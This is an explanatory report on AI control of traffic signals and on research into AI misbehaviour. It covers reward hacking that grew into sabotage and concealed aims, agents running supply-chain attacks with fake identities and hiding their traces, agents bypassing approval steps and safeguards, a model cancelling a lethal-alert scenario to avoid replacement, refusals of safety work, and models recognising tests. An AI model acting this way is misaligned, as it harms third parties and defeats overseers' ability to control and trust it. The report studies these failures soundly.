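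Modern monitors check for more than conflicting green signals. ITS International's *EDI launches new MMU2 SmartMonitor series* lists the checks in one American product, including two on the length of the yellow and all-red intervals. The first five rows of this table follow that list, and the remaining rows show states that none of the listed checks would reliably catch.

| State of the lights | What the monitor does |
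|---|---|
| Two streams of traffic that cross both have a green | Blocks it |
| One approach has no light at all | Blocks it |
| One signal shows two conflicting colours at once | Blocks it |
| The yellow is shorter than a fixed minimum | Blocks it |
| The yellow and all-red together are shorter than a fixed minimum | Blocks it |
| The yellow is above the minimum but too short for the speed of the road | Allows it |
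| A side street waits ten minutes for a green | Allows it |
| The lights change five times as often as usual | Allows it, if each yellow is long enough |

Traffic signals can correctly allow vehicles to move on crossing paths at the same time. Wisconsin DOT's edition of the national manual lets drivers turn on a flashing yellow arrow when other traffic may cross their path, and it has detailed rules for which displays may appear together. Someone therefore has to configure the monitor for each intersection's layout. If one AI agent prepared both the timing plan and the monitor's settings, a single misreading of the layout could introduce the same error into both, a small common-mode failure.

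The controller and the monitor also check each other. According to GlobalSpec's summary of NEMA TS 2, an American equipment standard, they exchange data regularly, and the controller can read everything the monitor records. City staff can then diagnose faults remotely, and an AI system managing the signals could use the same data to detect that it had tripped a monitor.

Flashing red also has drawbacks. A green signal must normally turn yellow before it turns red, but the Florida Department of Transportation's *Signals* exempts the monitor from this rule. The monitor can start flashing red at any moment, so a driver approaching at speed may see a green light change to flashing red without warning. At one intersection, the main result is a queue. If a bad software update tripped monitors across a city, the flashing red would prevent many collisions but leave ambulances stuck in gridlock.

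### When a yellow is too short

The yellow has to last long enough that a driver who is too close to stop can still reach the intersection before the red. On a level road, the standard formula is:

yellow = t + v ÷ 2a

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v is the car's speed and a is a comfortable rate of braking. A section of an engineering guide, *4.7.4 Vehicle timing*, gives typical values of 1 second for t and 10 feet per second squared for a. At 45 mph, which is 66 feet per second, the yellow should last 1 + 66/20 = 4.3 seconds.

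Suppose the controller shows a 3.0-second yellow instead. The driver needs about 284 feet to stop, 66 while reacting and another 218 while braking. In 3 seconds at full speed, the car covers only 198 feet. A driver who is between 198 and 284 feet from the line when the yellow appears can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before the red. To stop within 198 feet, the driver would have to brake at 16.5 feet per second squared. A good car can do that on a dry road, but the driver behind may not expect it.

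How bad a 3-second yellow is depends on the speed of the road:

| Speed | Yellow from the formula | Distance needed to stop | Distance covered in 3.0 seconds | Road with no good choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 2.8 s | 104 ft | 110 ft | None |
| 35 mph | 3.6 s | 183 ft | 154 ft | 29 ft |
| 45 mph | 4.3 s | 284 ft | 198 ft | 86 ft |
| 55 mph | 5.0 s | 406 ft | 242 ft | 164 ft |

A conflict monitor may accept a 3.0-second yellow on a road where it is too short, because the same yellow is adequate on a 25 mph street. Delaware's traffic rules, for example, recommend yellows of 3 to 6 seconds, with longer ones for faster roads. A monitor with one fixed minimum has to allow 3.0 seconds, or it would needlessly put slow streets into flashing red. It measures voltages and has no information about vehicle speeds. Delaware also allows the yellow to differ between timing plans on the same controller,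 so a person or AI system that writes the plans can change it. A monitor with a separate minimum for each approach could catch a yellow that is too short, provided that someone had entered the right speeds.

The all-red interval gives some protection. Some agencies set it to the time a car needs to clear the intersection, which is the intersection's width plus the car's length, divided by the car's speed. For a 20-foot car crossing a 70-foot intersection at 45 mph, that's 90 feet at 66 feet per second, or about 1.4 seconds. A driver who was just under 284 feet away when the yellow appeared and kept going would cross the stop line about 1.3 seconds after the light turned red. The cross traffic would get its green a moment later, while that car was still in the intersection. Cars starting from rest would probably reach its path too late to hit it, but a car already rolling towards the intersection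 when its light turned green might hit it.

If a lane carries 600 cars an hour, one arrives every six seconds on average. A car takes 1.3 seconds to cover the 86 feet, so about one light change in five would happen while a car is in that stretch. By this rough estimate, 40 changes an hour would affect nearly nine drivers per lane, most of whom will brake hard or get through safely. Shortening the yellow by 1.3 seconds on both roads frees about 104 seconds of green an hour, roughly 3% of the time, so a system trained only to reduce delay would do it despite the risk to these drivers.

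*Yellow Change Intervals*, a fact sheet from the US Federal Highway Administration, warns that an overlong yellow light can also be unsafe, because drivers may treat it as extra green and deliberately run the red. Official practice is an imperfect standard for judging an AI system's signal timing. A study for Arizona's transport department found that the department's recommended method could produce yellows that didn't meet the needs of Arizona drivers.

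### What crash records show

The strongest study of the question is a randomised trial, *Changes in Crash Risk Following Re-Timing of Traffic Signal Change Intervals* (Retting and Chapline, 2002), which divided 122 intersections into experimental and control groups. It aimed to bring the yellow and all-red intervals at the experimental sites into line with a practice proposed by the Institute of Transportation Engineers. Human engineers had left 40 of the 51 eligible experimental sites out of line with this practice, so those sites needed new timings. The trial then followed crashes for three years.

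The CMF Clearinghouse, a public catalogue of road safety studies, records results as factors, where 1 means no change and 0.9 means 10% fewer crashes. Its entry *Modify change plus clearance interval to ITE 1985 Proposed Recommended Practice* lists a factor of 0.63 for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. The 95% ranges in this table come from the catalogue's standard errors.

| Type of crash | Factor | Approximate 95% range |
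|---|---|---|
| Involving pedestrians or cyclists | 0.63 | 0.32 to 0.94 |
| Angle crashes, usually between cars on crossing paths | 0.96 | 0.55 to 1.37 |
| Rear-end crashes with injuries | 1.08 | 0.67 to 1.49 |

Only the result for pedestrians and cyclists looks like a real effect, and even that is less certain than it seems. For angle and rear-end crashes, the catalogue lists an adjusted standard error about a fifth larger than the original. It lists none for pedestrians and cyclists, but the same increase would widen their range to about 1, which means no effect.

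The result for angle crashes is the surprising one, because a short yellow ought to cause those crashes. The trial doesn't show that a short yellow is harmless to drivers, since a range of 0.55 to 1.37 is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a large harm. It also tested corrections to timings that engineers had chosen in good faith. Nobody has randomly assigned intersections to have dangerously short yellows, so no trial has measured the effect of the imagined controller.

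According to FHWA's fact sheet, properly timed yellow lights reduce total crashes by 8–14%, injury crashes by 12% and red-light running by 36–50%. FHWA takes the crash figures from catalogue entries 380 and 384. The trial's results are entries 382, 383 and 385, so the crash figures could well come from the same trial and may not be independent evidence. The large effect on red-light running is easier to believe, because drivers run red lights far more often than they crash, and researchers can count the violations in days.

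Crashes are so rare and random that collecting reliable data often takes several years (*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts*, 2026). If the crash rate rose by 14% at an intersection that usually has five crashes a year, it would average less than one extra crash a year, which could easily be chance. Detecting the increase would require pooling data from many intersections.

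The harm would also be spread out. Suppose a city-wide system shortened the yellow light at 2,000 intersections, and this caused one extra death a year at one in fifty of them. Forty more people would die each year, but probably no more than a few in any one crash. That would be a serious disaster, yet it might never meet the requirement in California's law of more than fifty casualties in a single incident.

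### How AI learns to run a signal

Most research on AI traffic signals uses reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. The system receives information called the state, such as the number of cars queuing in each lane. It then chooses an action, often which traffic movements should get a green light, and receives a score, called the reward, for what happens afterwards. Over many simulated hours of traffic, it gradually learns to choose the actions that earned more reward more often.

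*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied this to a simulated section of North Avenue in Atlanta with seven signalised intersections. At each intersection, the reward is:

reward = −(sum of each car's delay ÷ the longest delay expected there)

A perfect score is zero, which means nobody is delayed. The formula has no term for collisions, near misses or hard braking. If two policies delay cars equally but one causes more near misses, training does not favor the safer one.

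Such rewards produce efficient signals, at least in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller at a single intersection cut average delay by 46.3% compared with fixed timings and by 34.4% compared with actuated signals, which follow set rules in response to detectors.

The controller in that study decides how to divide the green time. The imagined controller also controlled the yellow, which the research systems here don't seem to do. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that real signal programs limit the AI further by setting a minimum green, requiring clearance intervals and often fixing the order of the phases. When Al Rafi and colleagues added such rules to simulations based on real signal plans from two Arizona cities, some versions ruled out about 43% of the switches that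 a simulator would normally allow. The controller ignored any forbidden switch the AI requested and kept the current lights.

AI systems usually have narrow permissions over traffic signals, as two well-known deployments show. Google's Green Light project uses driving data to recommend timing changes, which city engineers can accept or reject. Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University first installed in Pittsburgh in 2012, controls signals directly by repeatedly planning when each green should end, but engineers set the shortest and longest greens, and the yellow stays fixed. Surtrac is also a planning system, so it has no learned reward to exploit.

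A yellow light that is too short is more likely to come from a general-purpose AI agent that helps with a city's engineering work. An agent asked to retime forty intersections has to write complete timing plans, including the yellow and all-red intervals. It could malfunction and copy a 3.0-second yellow from a 25 mph street to a 45 mph road, or it could shorten every interval because its instructions mentioned only delay. In both cases the conflict monitor might accept the plan, and the last real safeguard would be an engineer who checked the speeds.

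### What a delay target leaves out

A controller that can't alter the length of the yellow light can still make a road more dangerous by changing the lights more often. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a system to run mid-block crosswalk signals, and it switched them 284 times on average, compared with 54 times under fixed timing. The frequent switching made sense there because pedestrians waited much less, and crosswalks without signals had produced up to 28.1 conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians at the highest traffic level. But every change makes some drivers decide quickly whether to stop. On a fast road, five times as many changes means roughly five times as many of those decisions, and the checks in the signal cabinet don't count them.

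Optimising for a narrow target can also move the problem elsewhere. The study with the 46.3% improvement warns that a signal that clears its own queue faster may simply send more cars to the next intersection. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared several rewards and found that some shortened travel times but lowered throughput, raised emissions or caused unstable behaviour. If the next block is already full, extra cars can get stuck in the intersection and block the cross street, including any ambulance on it.

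Adding more goals to the reward creates more room for mistakes. Al Rafi and colleagues measured fairness between approaches by comparing how many cars from each one had got through. In total gridlock no approach gets any cars through, so their first version counted all approaches as treated equally, and a policy that jammed the intersection scored better than one that was actually fair. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting, which is very large in gridlock. They were looking for flaws in a simulator, where a jam does no harm, but a city might discover the same flaw in rush-hour traffic.

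They also tested how much it matters when the reward omits something the city cares about. They trained controllers on their ordinary reward and then scored them on a hidden objective, which in one setting gave most of its weight to avoiding near misses. On every network and in every setting, these controllers did worse than one trained directly on the hidden objective. They tried three repair methods, giving each only an overall score from each deployed run. The method that inferred the hidden weights from those scores helped, but the other two made the controllers perform worse than with no repair.

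Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had already shown a more alarming version of the problem. Their traffic task involved self-driving cars on a simulated highway with no signals. The true goal was to keep commutes short and driving smooth, but in one experiment they rewarded average speed instead. AI systems with small neural networks learned to merge from the ramp with only a slight effect on other traffic. Larger networks learned to stop their car on the ramp and never merge. This stranded the people in that car but raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway kept moving quickly.

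Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy objectives in four simulated settings, including a pandemic and a video game. For five of the proxies, including three of the four used for traffic, the true reward fell as the researchers gave the system more capacity, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. Most of the proxies generally correlated with the true reward, so a designer who checked only that correlation would have thought them safe. In one experiment, finer control over the cars' acceleration also lowered the true reward, which is a reason for caution about giving a signal controller more settings to adjust.

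These were small systems in toy settings, and four of the nine proxies did no harm. But the experiments show that a proxy that is tolerable under one optimiser can become harmful under a better one, with little warning. If a city trained a modest signal controller to reduce delay and saw no trouble for a year, it would have weak grounds for expecting the same from a more capable replacement.

### Simulated conflicts and crashes

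A few studies measure safety directly. The latest, *Slower but Faster* (2026), compares ordinary signals with a scheme in which traffic organises itself. At one level of demand, the scheme had 11.1 collisions per simulated run, compared with 36.6 for actuated signals. Despite this result, the scheme's 2-second interval was not the safest setting available, because it was a compromise between safety and delay.

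Al Rafi and colleagues measured near misses by time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car traveling at 66 feet per second is 40 feet behind one traveling at 36 feet per second, they will collide in 1.3 seconds unless somebody reacts. They counted any time below 1.5 seconds as a conflict.

Both studies used SUMO, a popular open-source traffic simulator, but their reports about it are hard to reconcile. Al Rafi and colleagues consider it collision-free by design, because cars that would have crashed at a junction make an emergency stop instead. *Slower but Faster* recorded many collisions and no emergency stops. The road layout may partly explain this. SUMO decides which car should yield only within a single junction, so where junctions are very close together, cars from neighbouring junctions can meet without either giving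 way. Some of the 36.6 collisions may therefore be artefacts of the simulator. The comparison between the two schemes could still be sound, but the number of collisions can't be used to predict how many would happen on a real street.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that a safety term in the reward can help. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* studied robot vehicles that decide for themselves when to enter an intersection. With 90% robot vehicles, a reward that covered safety, fairness and efficiency gave a conflict rate of 2.85%, compared with 20.58% for an earlier method that focused on efficiency. Waiting times were about the same or shorter. The new method also routed the vehicles differently, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

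*Safety-Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Traffic Flow Optimization in a 3D City-Wide Simulation Environment* (2025) simulated city traffic in a video game engine that models the physics of collisions. A reward that put safety ahead of efficiency reduced serious collisions more than threefold, but it also reduced the total distance cars travelled more than threefold. If both fell by the same proportion, the number of serious collisions per mile didn't change, and the system had mostly learned to keep cars from moving. A city would notice this failure quickly because drivers would be stuck at red lights.

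### What simulation can't show

A controller that works in one simulator may fail even in another simulator. Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers in the CityFlow simulator and used a second one, SUMO, to stand in for the real world. At one intersection in Bullhead City, Arizona, the average trip took about 118 seconds in training. When they limited the detectors to the last 100 metres before the stop line, which is farther than most real detectors reach, the average trip took 2,333 seconds, or nearly 39 minutes. With fixed timing, which doesn't use detectors, it took 183 seconds under the same conditions. A method that reconstructed the missing information brought the learned controller back to within ten seconds of its original performance.

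This would be a bad malfunction, though it's the worst kind of case in the study. The same restriction added only about 36 seconds at an intersection in Tempe. The result matters because real detectors are unreliable. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 loop detectors on freeways, in which a quarter reported nothing and the others missed 29% of their measurements on average. In their own tests, failed detectors did less harm than detectors with a short range, but some methods meant to compensate for the failures made the traffic worse.

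Simulated drivers are also too simple to settle safety questions. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* notes that earlier safety studies mostly relied on simulated drivers that follow fairly basic rules. Real drivers look at their phones, speed up at yellow lights, and change their habits once they learn that a particular light is short. An AI system trained among simple drivers does not encounter these behaviors in training.

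The near-miss measure used by Al Rafi and colleagues covers only rear-end conflicts, because they consider those the kind that signal control causes, and they leave pedestrians for future work. But a short yellow is dangerous because cars on crossing paths can collide, and the clearest benefit in the randomised trial was to pedestrians and cyclists. A controller could therefore do well on their safety objective while making the intersection more dangerous for the people most likely to be killed there.

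Some researchers connect a simulator to a commercial signal controller so that real hardware processes each command. Adding a real conflict monitor would show within an afternoon whether it accepts the plan with the 3.0-second yellow or sets the signals flashing. Finding out what drivers do in those 86 feet of road would still require observing them on a real street.

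## Controlled experiments on how AI models fail and sabotage

An AI agent that writes signal timings for a city can make consistent or erratic mistakes with yellow lights. A consistent agent gives the same 45 mph road a yellow of 3.0 seconds, which is too short, in every plan. An erratic one usually gets that road right but occasionally gets it or another road wrong. Testing the agent once on every road would expose all the consistent mistakes but miss most of the roads where an erratic agent may go wrong later.

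Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of mistake language models make. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, or in its fellowship programme. They started from a standard formula in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual attempts around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

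error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

It is 0 when a model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 when its answers are correct on average and all the error comes from variation between them.

Suppose two models each choose how long yellow lights last on ten roads. A yellow light scores 1 if it is too short and 0 if it is long enough, so a perfect model would average 0 on every road.

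| | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of mistakes | Always wrong on two roads, always right on eight | Wrong one time in five on every road |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Total bias² | 2 × 1² = 2 | 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 |
| Total variance | 0 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 ÷ 2 = 0% | 1.6 ÷ 2 = 80% |

Different remedies suit the two models. If the city asks the erratic model for five plans and takes the majority answer for each road, the error rate drops from 20% to about 6%. Majority voting wouldn't help the consistent model, which would repeat its two mistakes in all five plans and in every other city that used it (a common-mode failure). But once an engineer found the two mistakes, they would be easy to fix permanently.

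### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). They also included SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software faults and automated tests check the result, and safety questions on subjects such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Unless they noted otherwise, the researchers had each model attempt each question at least 30 times, changing the random seed each time and, for GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt.

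For multiple-choice questions, they compared probabilities instead of marking answers right or wrong. Bias was the distance between the correct answer and the model's average distribution of probabilities over the options, and variance was the typical distance between that average and a single attempt. They measured both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Two other formulas gave broadly similar results. For SWE-bench, they recorded each automated test as passed or failed and used squared error, as in the example of the ten roads. For open-ended safety questions, which have no correct answer from which to measure bias, they converted the answers into lists of numbers and measured only the scatter.

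Their clearest result was that error-incoherence rose in every setting as models reasoned longer or agents took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so to control for difficulty they also compared attempts at the same question, divided at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was weaker than that of length.

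Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they stayed equally inconsistent or became more so. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of several sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the larger ones aimed at nearly the right point but still strayed on the way. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by incoherence. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent, though the survey measured only people's opinions.

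Combining several attempts made errors more consistent. The researchers drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Doubling the group size roughly halved the variance and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. A city could use this method by comparing ten draft timing plans before installing one, but a grid agent can't open a circuit breaker ten times and average the results, because the first attempt changes the grid.

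### From erratic errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Pursuing such a goal over months would require consistent behaviour through very long tasks, and they found that models were least consistent on long tasks. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, so the researchers doubt that scale alone will eliminate the inconsistency.

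They suggest, but did not test, two reasons for the pattern. First, a language model generates one state after another, and only a tiny share of all systems that do this optimise a fixed goal. Second, small deviations build up over a long task unless corrected, and many actions in the physical world can't be undone.

The argument from rarity is weak by itself. Very few possible arrangements of steel are bridges, but engineers build bridges reliably because they set out to. AI companies are likewise trying to build agents that stick to a task until it's done.

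Error-incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a new model cuts squared bias from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although erratic error has fallen by more than half. Anyone estimating the number of accidents needs the amounts of bias and variance as well as the ratio.

A more serious objection is that variable behaviour can serve a steady aim. Suppose an agent repeats one repair job many times and does harm in a fraction p of the attempts. Its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. A saboteur that set a relay wrongly one time in ten, choosing occasions when nobody was likely to check, would score 90%, and so would an honest agent that made the same mistake at random just as often. Their scores would match because the measure is based only on outcomes, not on the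 reasons for them.

When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about its own disconnection, it answered differently nearly every time. This variation is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal of staying switched on, although a model's written answers are a poor guide to what it would do if it controlled a server.

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers and saw little sign that their models had learned from a badly specified objective. They worry that if developers train on such an objective, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. They also tested only models from 2025, and more capable agents may be more consistent on tasks of the same length.

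### Cheating that grew into sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported much more purposeful-looking misbehaviour in an experiment at Anthropic. They first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit with the signal for success before any of the tests had run. They then trained the model by trial and error on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were open to such tricks.

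The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that no task had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own project, including a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it deliberately weakened the code in 12% of attempts. The detectors it produced were on average 65% as effective as those of a comparison model. In half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims.

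This is sabotage in the strict sense, because the model's written reasoning showed that the damage was deliberate. Yet if the 12% rate applied evenly to each task, the sabotage would have an error-incoherence of 88%, so the measure of incoherence can mislead.

After ordinary safety training, in which people rate a model's replies, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in some of the tasks where it acted as an agent. A utility that vetted such a model by talking to it would have found little wrong.

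Preventing the cheating worked, as did safety training on a wider variety of situations. Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misalignment fell by 75–90%. The researchers think that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the association. Anthropic reported that it had begun using this method for its own models.

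MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately made the cheating likely by supplying documents about the tricks and choosing tasks with known loopholes. Models also cheat outside such experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, according to its own summary. An agent rewarded for closing repair tickets could learn to close them without doing the repairs, but nobody has shown that this cheating would spread to tampering with the inspection software.

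AISI has also tested for sabotage in models it had not first trained to cheat. In an April 2026 study, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models work on AI safety research, which a misaligned system might have a motive to sabotage. They confirmed no case of sabotage, according to a summary by Nexairi Mentis. Two of the models, both from Anthropic, often refused the work, citing the direction of the research or their own possible part in the training. Refusal is far better than hidden damage, but a missing command can also be an unsafe control action on a power grid.

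### The UK institute's tests on hacking tasks

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took hostile action against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise with seven models and 122 runs. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

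| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent, so these shares are poor estimates of how often a fresh agent would misbehave. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5. The zero for the five other models is weak evidence that they would not misbehave, because each had only about nine runs. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still get through nine without misbehaving about once in 13 tries.

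In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in software that other people would install, which is called a supply-chain attack. It researched the maintainers of a public project, submitted the code, and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

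AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking activity. It had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had no real-time monitoring of the runs. General security monitoring eventually detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The agents did not break out of their test machines or try to. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do with the internet.

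Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. His criticism of the set-up is fair, but it doesn't explain why an agent would deceive a stranger without being told to. AISI attributes the deception to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended but broke the rules anyway.

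Like the Hugging Face breach, these attacks fit the proxy category better than sabotage, because solving the challenge was a proxy for what the testers wanted.

AISI then tested for such behaviour entirely inside a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. It mainly tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created false identities, delivered malicious code and posted comments from fake accounts that argued against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated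 internet targets.

Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The same failure could happen at a power company if the night desk that receives its agent's requests had an automatic reply turned on.

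OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra kept to its authorised scope better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about one task in 1,600 and one in 740.

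Both sets of results can be correct. Most coding tasks have a legitimate solution that a good model finds quickly, so it gains little by breaking a rule. Hacking challenges reward getting around obstacles, and a more capable model can get around more of them. A more capable agent could therefore be safer than a weaker one during routine pump maintenance, but more dangerous when no permitted action would restore the pressure.

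### Agents in charge of equipment

Computer servers are the easiest infrastructure to simulate faithfully, because the copy can run the same software as the original. Some of Astra's 34 flags came from work on simulated servers. According to Socket, Astra altered a deployment script to get past a safeguard on a live service, and bypassed access controls to create users directly in a database. In another task, it enabled every available action, turned off the approval step for each one, and then scheduled an automated job. Because the flags record behaviour in a simulation, they don't show how much damage would have followed. But the deployment safeguard and the approval steps closely resemble the checks around a substation, and Astra bypassed or disabled them to get ordinary work done.

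In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic researchers Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email and alerts. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. An automatic alert would summon help, but the model could cancel it using a feature meant for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs, and in the story the executive died. The researchers called the scenario extremely contrived. They had given the model a motive, an opportunity and few other options, so the result shows that such an action is possible, but not how often it would occur.

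Plain error is a more likely danger in maintenance than sabotage. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested for it by having one language model simulate the tools that another was using. The 144 test cases covered 36 sets of tools whose misuse could do serious harm, and many of the instructions left out something that a careful worker would have asked about. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. Human reviewers thought that about two-thirds of the failures the method identified could have happened with real tools. The models are now very old, so the rate is weak evidence about agents in 2026, but the method could be extended to a waterworks or a rail depot with little effort.

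Infrastructure agents will often work in groups, which single-agent tests don't cover. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents passed work down a chain of command. In some of these hierarchies, a longer chain led to more unauthorised actions, even while the group completed more of its tasks. Agents built on the same model also tended to fail together, which supports the earlier calculation about ten waterworks that use one model.

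There is much less evidence on language-model agents that run a simulated grid or plant and face a full range of faults. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposed and actual uses of agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, large computing centres and communication networks. It found that all four fields lacked a standard way to evaluate whether an agent can be trusted, and that general tests of agents miss failures specific to each field. A coding test, for instance, would not penalise an agent for a correct switching order that arrives two seconds too late.

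The traffic simulations come closer to operating real equipment, but their controllers were small, specialised systems. No experiment described here had a general-purpose agent run realistic equipment for months while researchers counted its harmful actions. That gap matters more for the imagined repair agent than for the traffic controller, because the repair agent's faults would stay hidden until a storm.

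### How far staged tests predict behaviour in service

A harm rate from a test can be misleading if the test changed the conditions. AISI's agents worked without filters that the public versions have, so its rates probably overstate the risk of supply-chain attacks by those versions. Accounting for filters would do little to lower the estimated risk from a repair agent, because cyber classifiers are designed to detect hacking, and a wrong relay setting or a 3.0-second yellow traffic light looks like an ordinary engineering entry.

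Results also apply only to the system that produced them. Pan, Hong and Xie advise retesting the affected parts whenever anyone changes the model, prompt, tools, permissions or workflow, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. An agent that receives monthly updates could need much of its testing repeated every month.

Showing that a system rarely causes harm can take a very large number of tests. If a system gets through n independent trials without a harmful action, engineers can be 95% confident that its rate of harm is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that an agent does harm in fewer than one job in 10,000, a utility would need about 30,000 clean trials. AISI's 122 runs could have ruled out only rates above about 2.5%, even if every run had been clean and had used the same model. OpenAI's simulation was large enough to detect much rarer behaviour, but only behaviour that coding tasks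 bring out and that its monitors can detect.

A single success rate can also obscure how often an erratic agent will fail over repeated use. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend reporting how often a system succeeds in all of several attempts. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each job right, independently of the others, has only about a 36% chance of completing twenty jobs without a mistake.

One comparison suggests that simulations can estimate the rate of misconduct to the right order of magnitude. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in 1 of 35 live runs, or 3%, and completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 6.3% of runs. The agreement is encouraging but could easily be luck, because the tasks and definitions of misconduct differed, and one event in 35 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 15%. AISI says that knowledge of past incidents helps in assessing new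 models, but that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test. AISI called this the main limitation of its work on Astra, which may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Such signs can be slight. In April 2026 AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside an isolated test machine. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent named the institute, identified one of the operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

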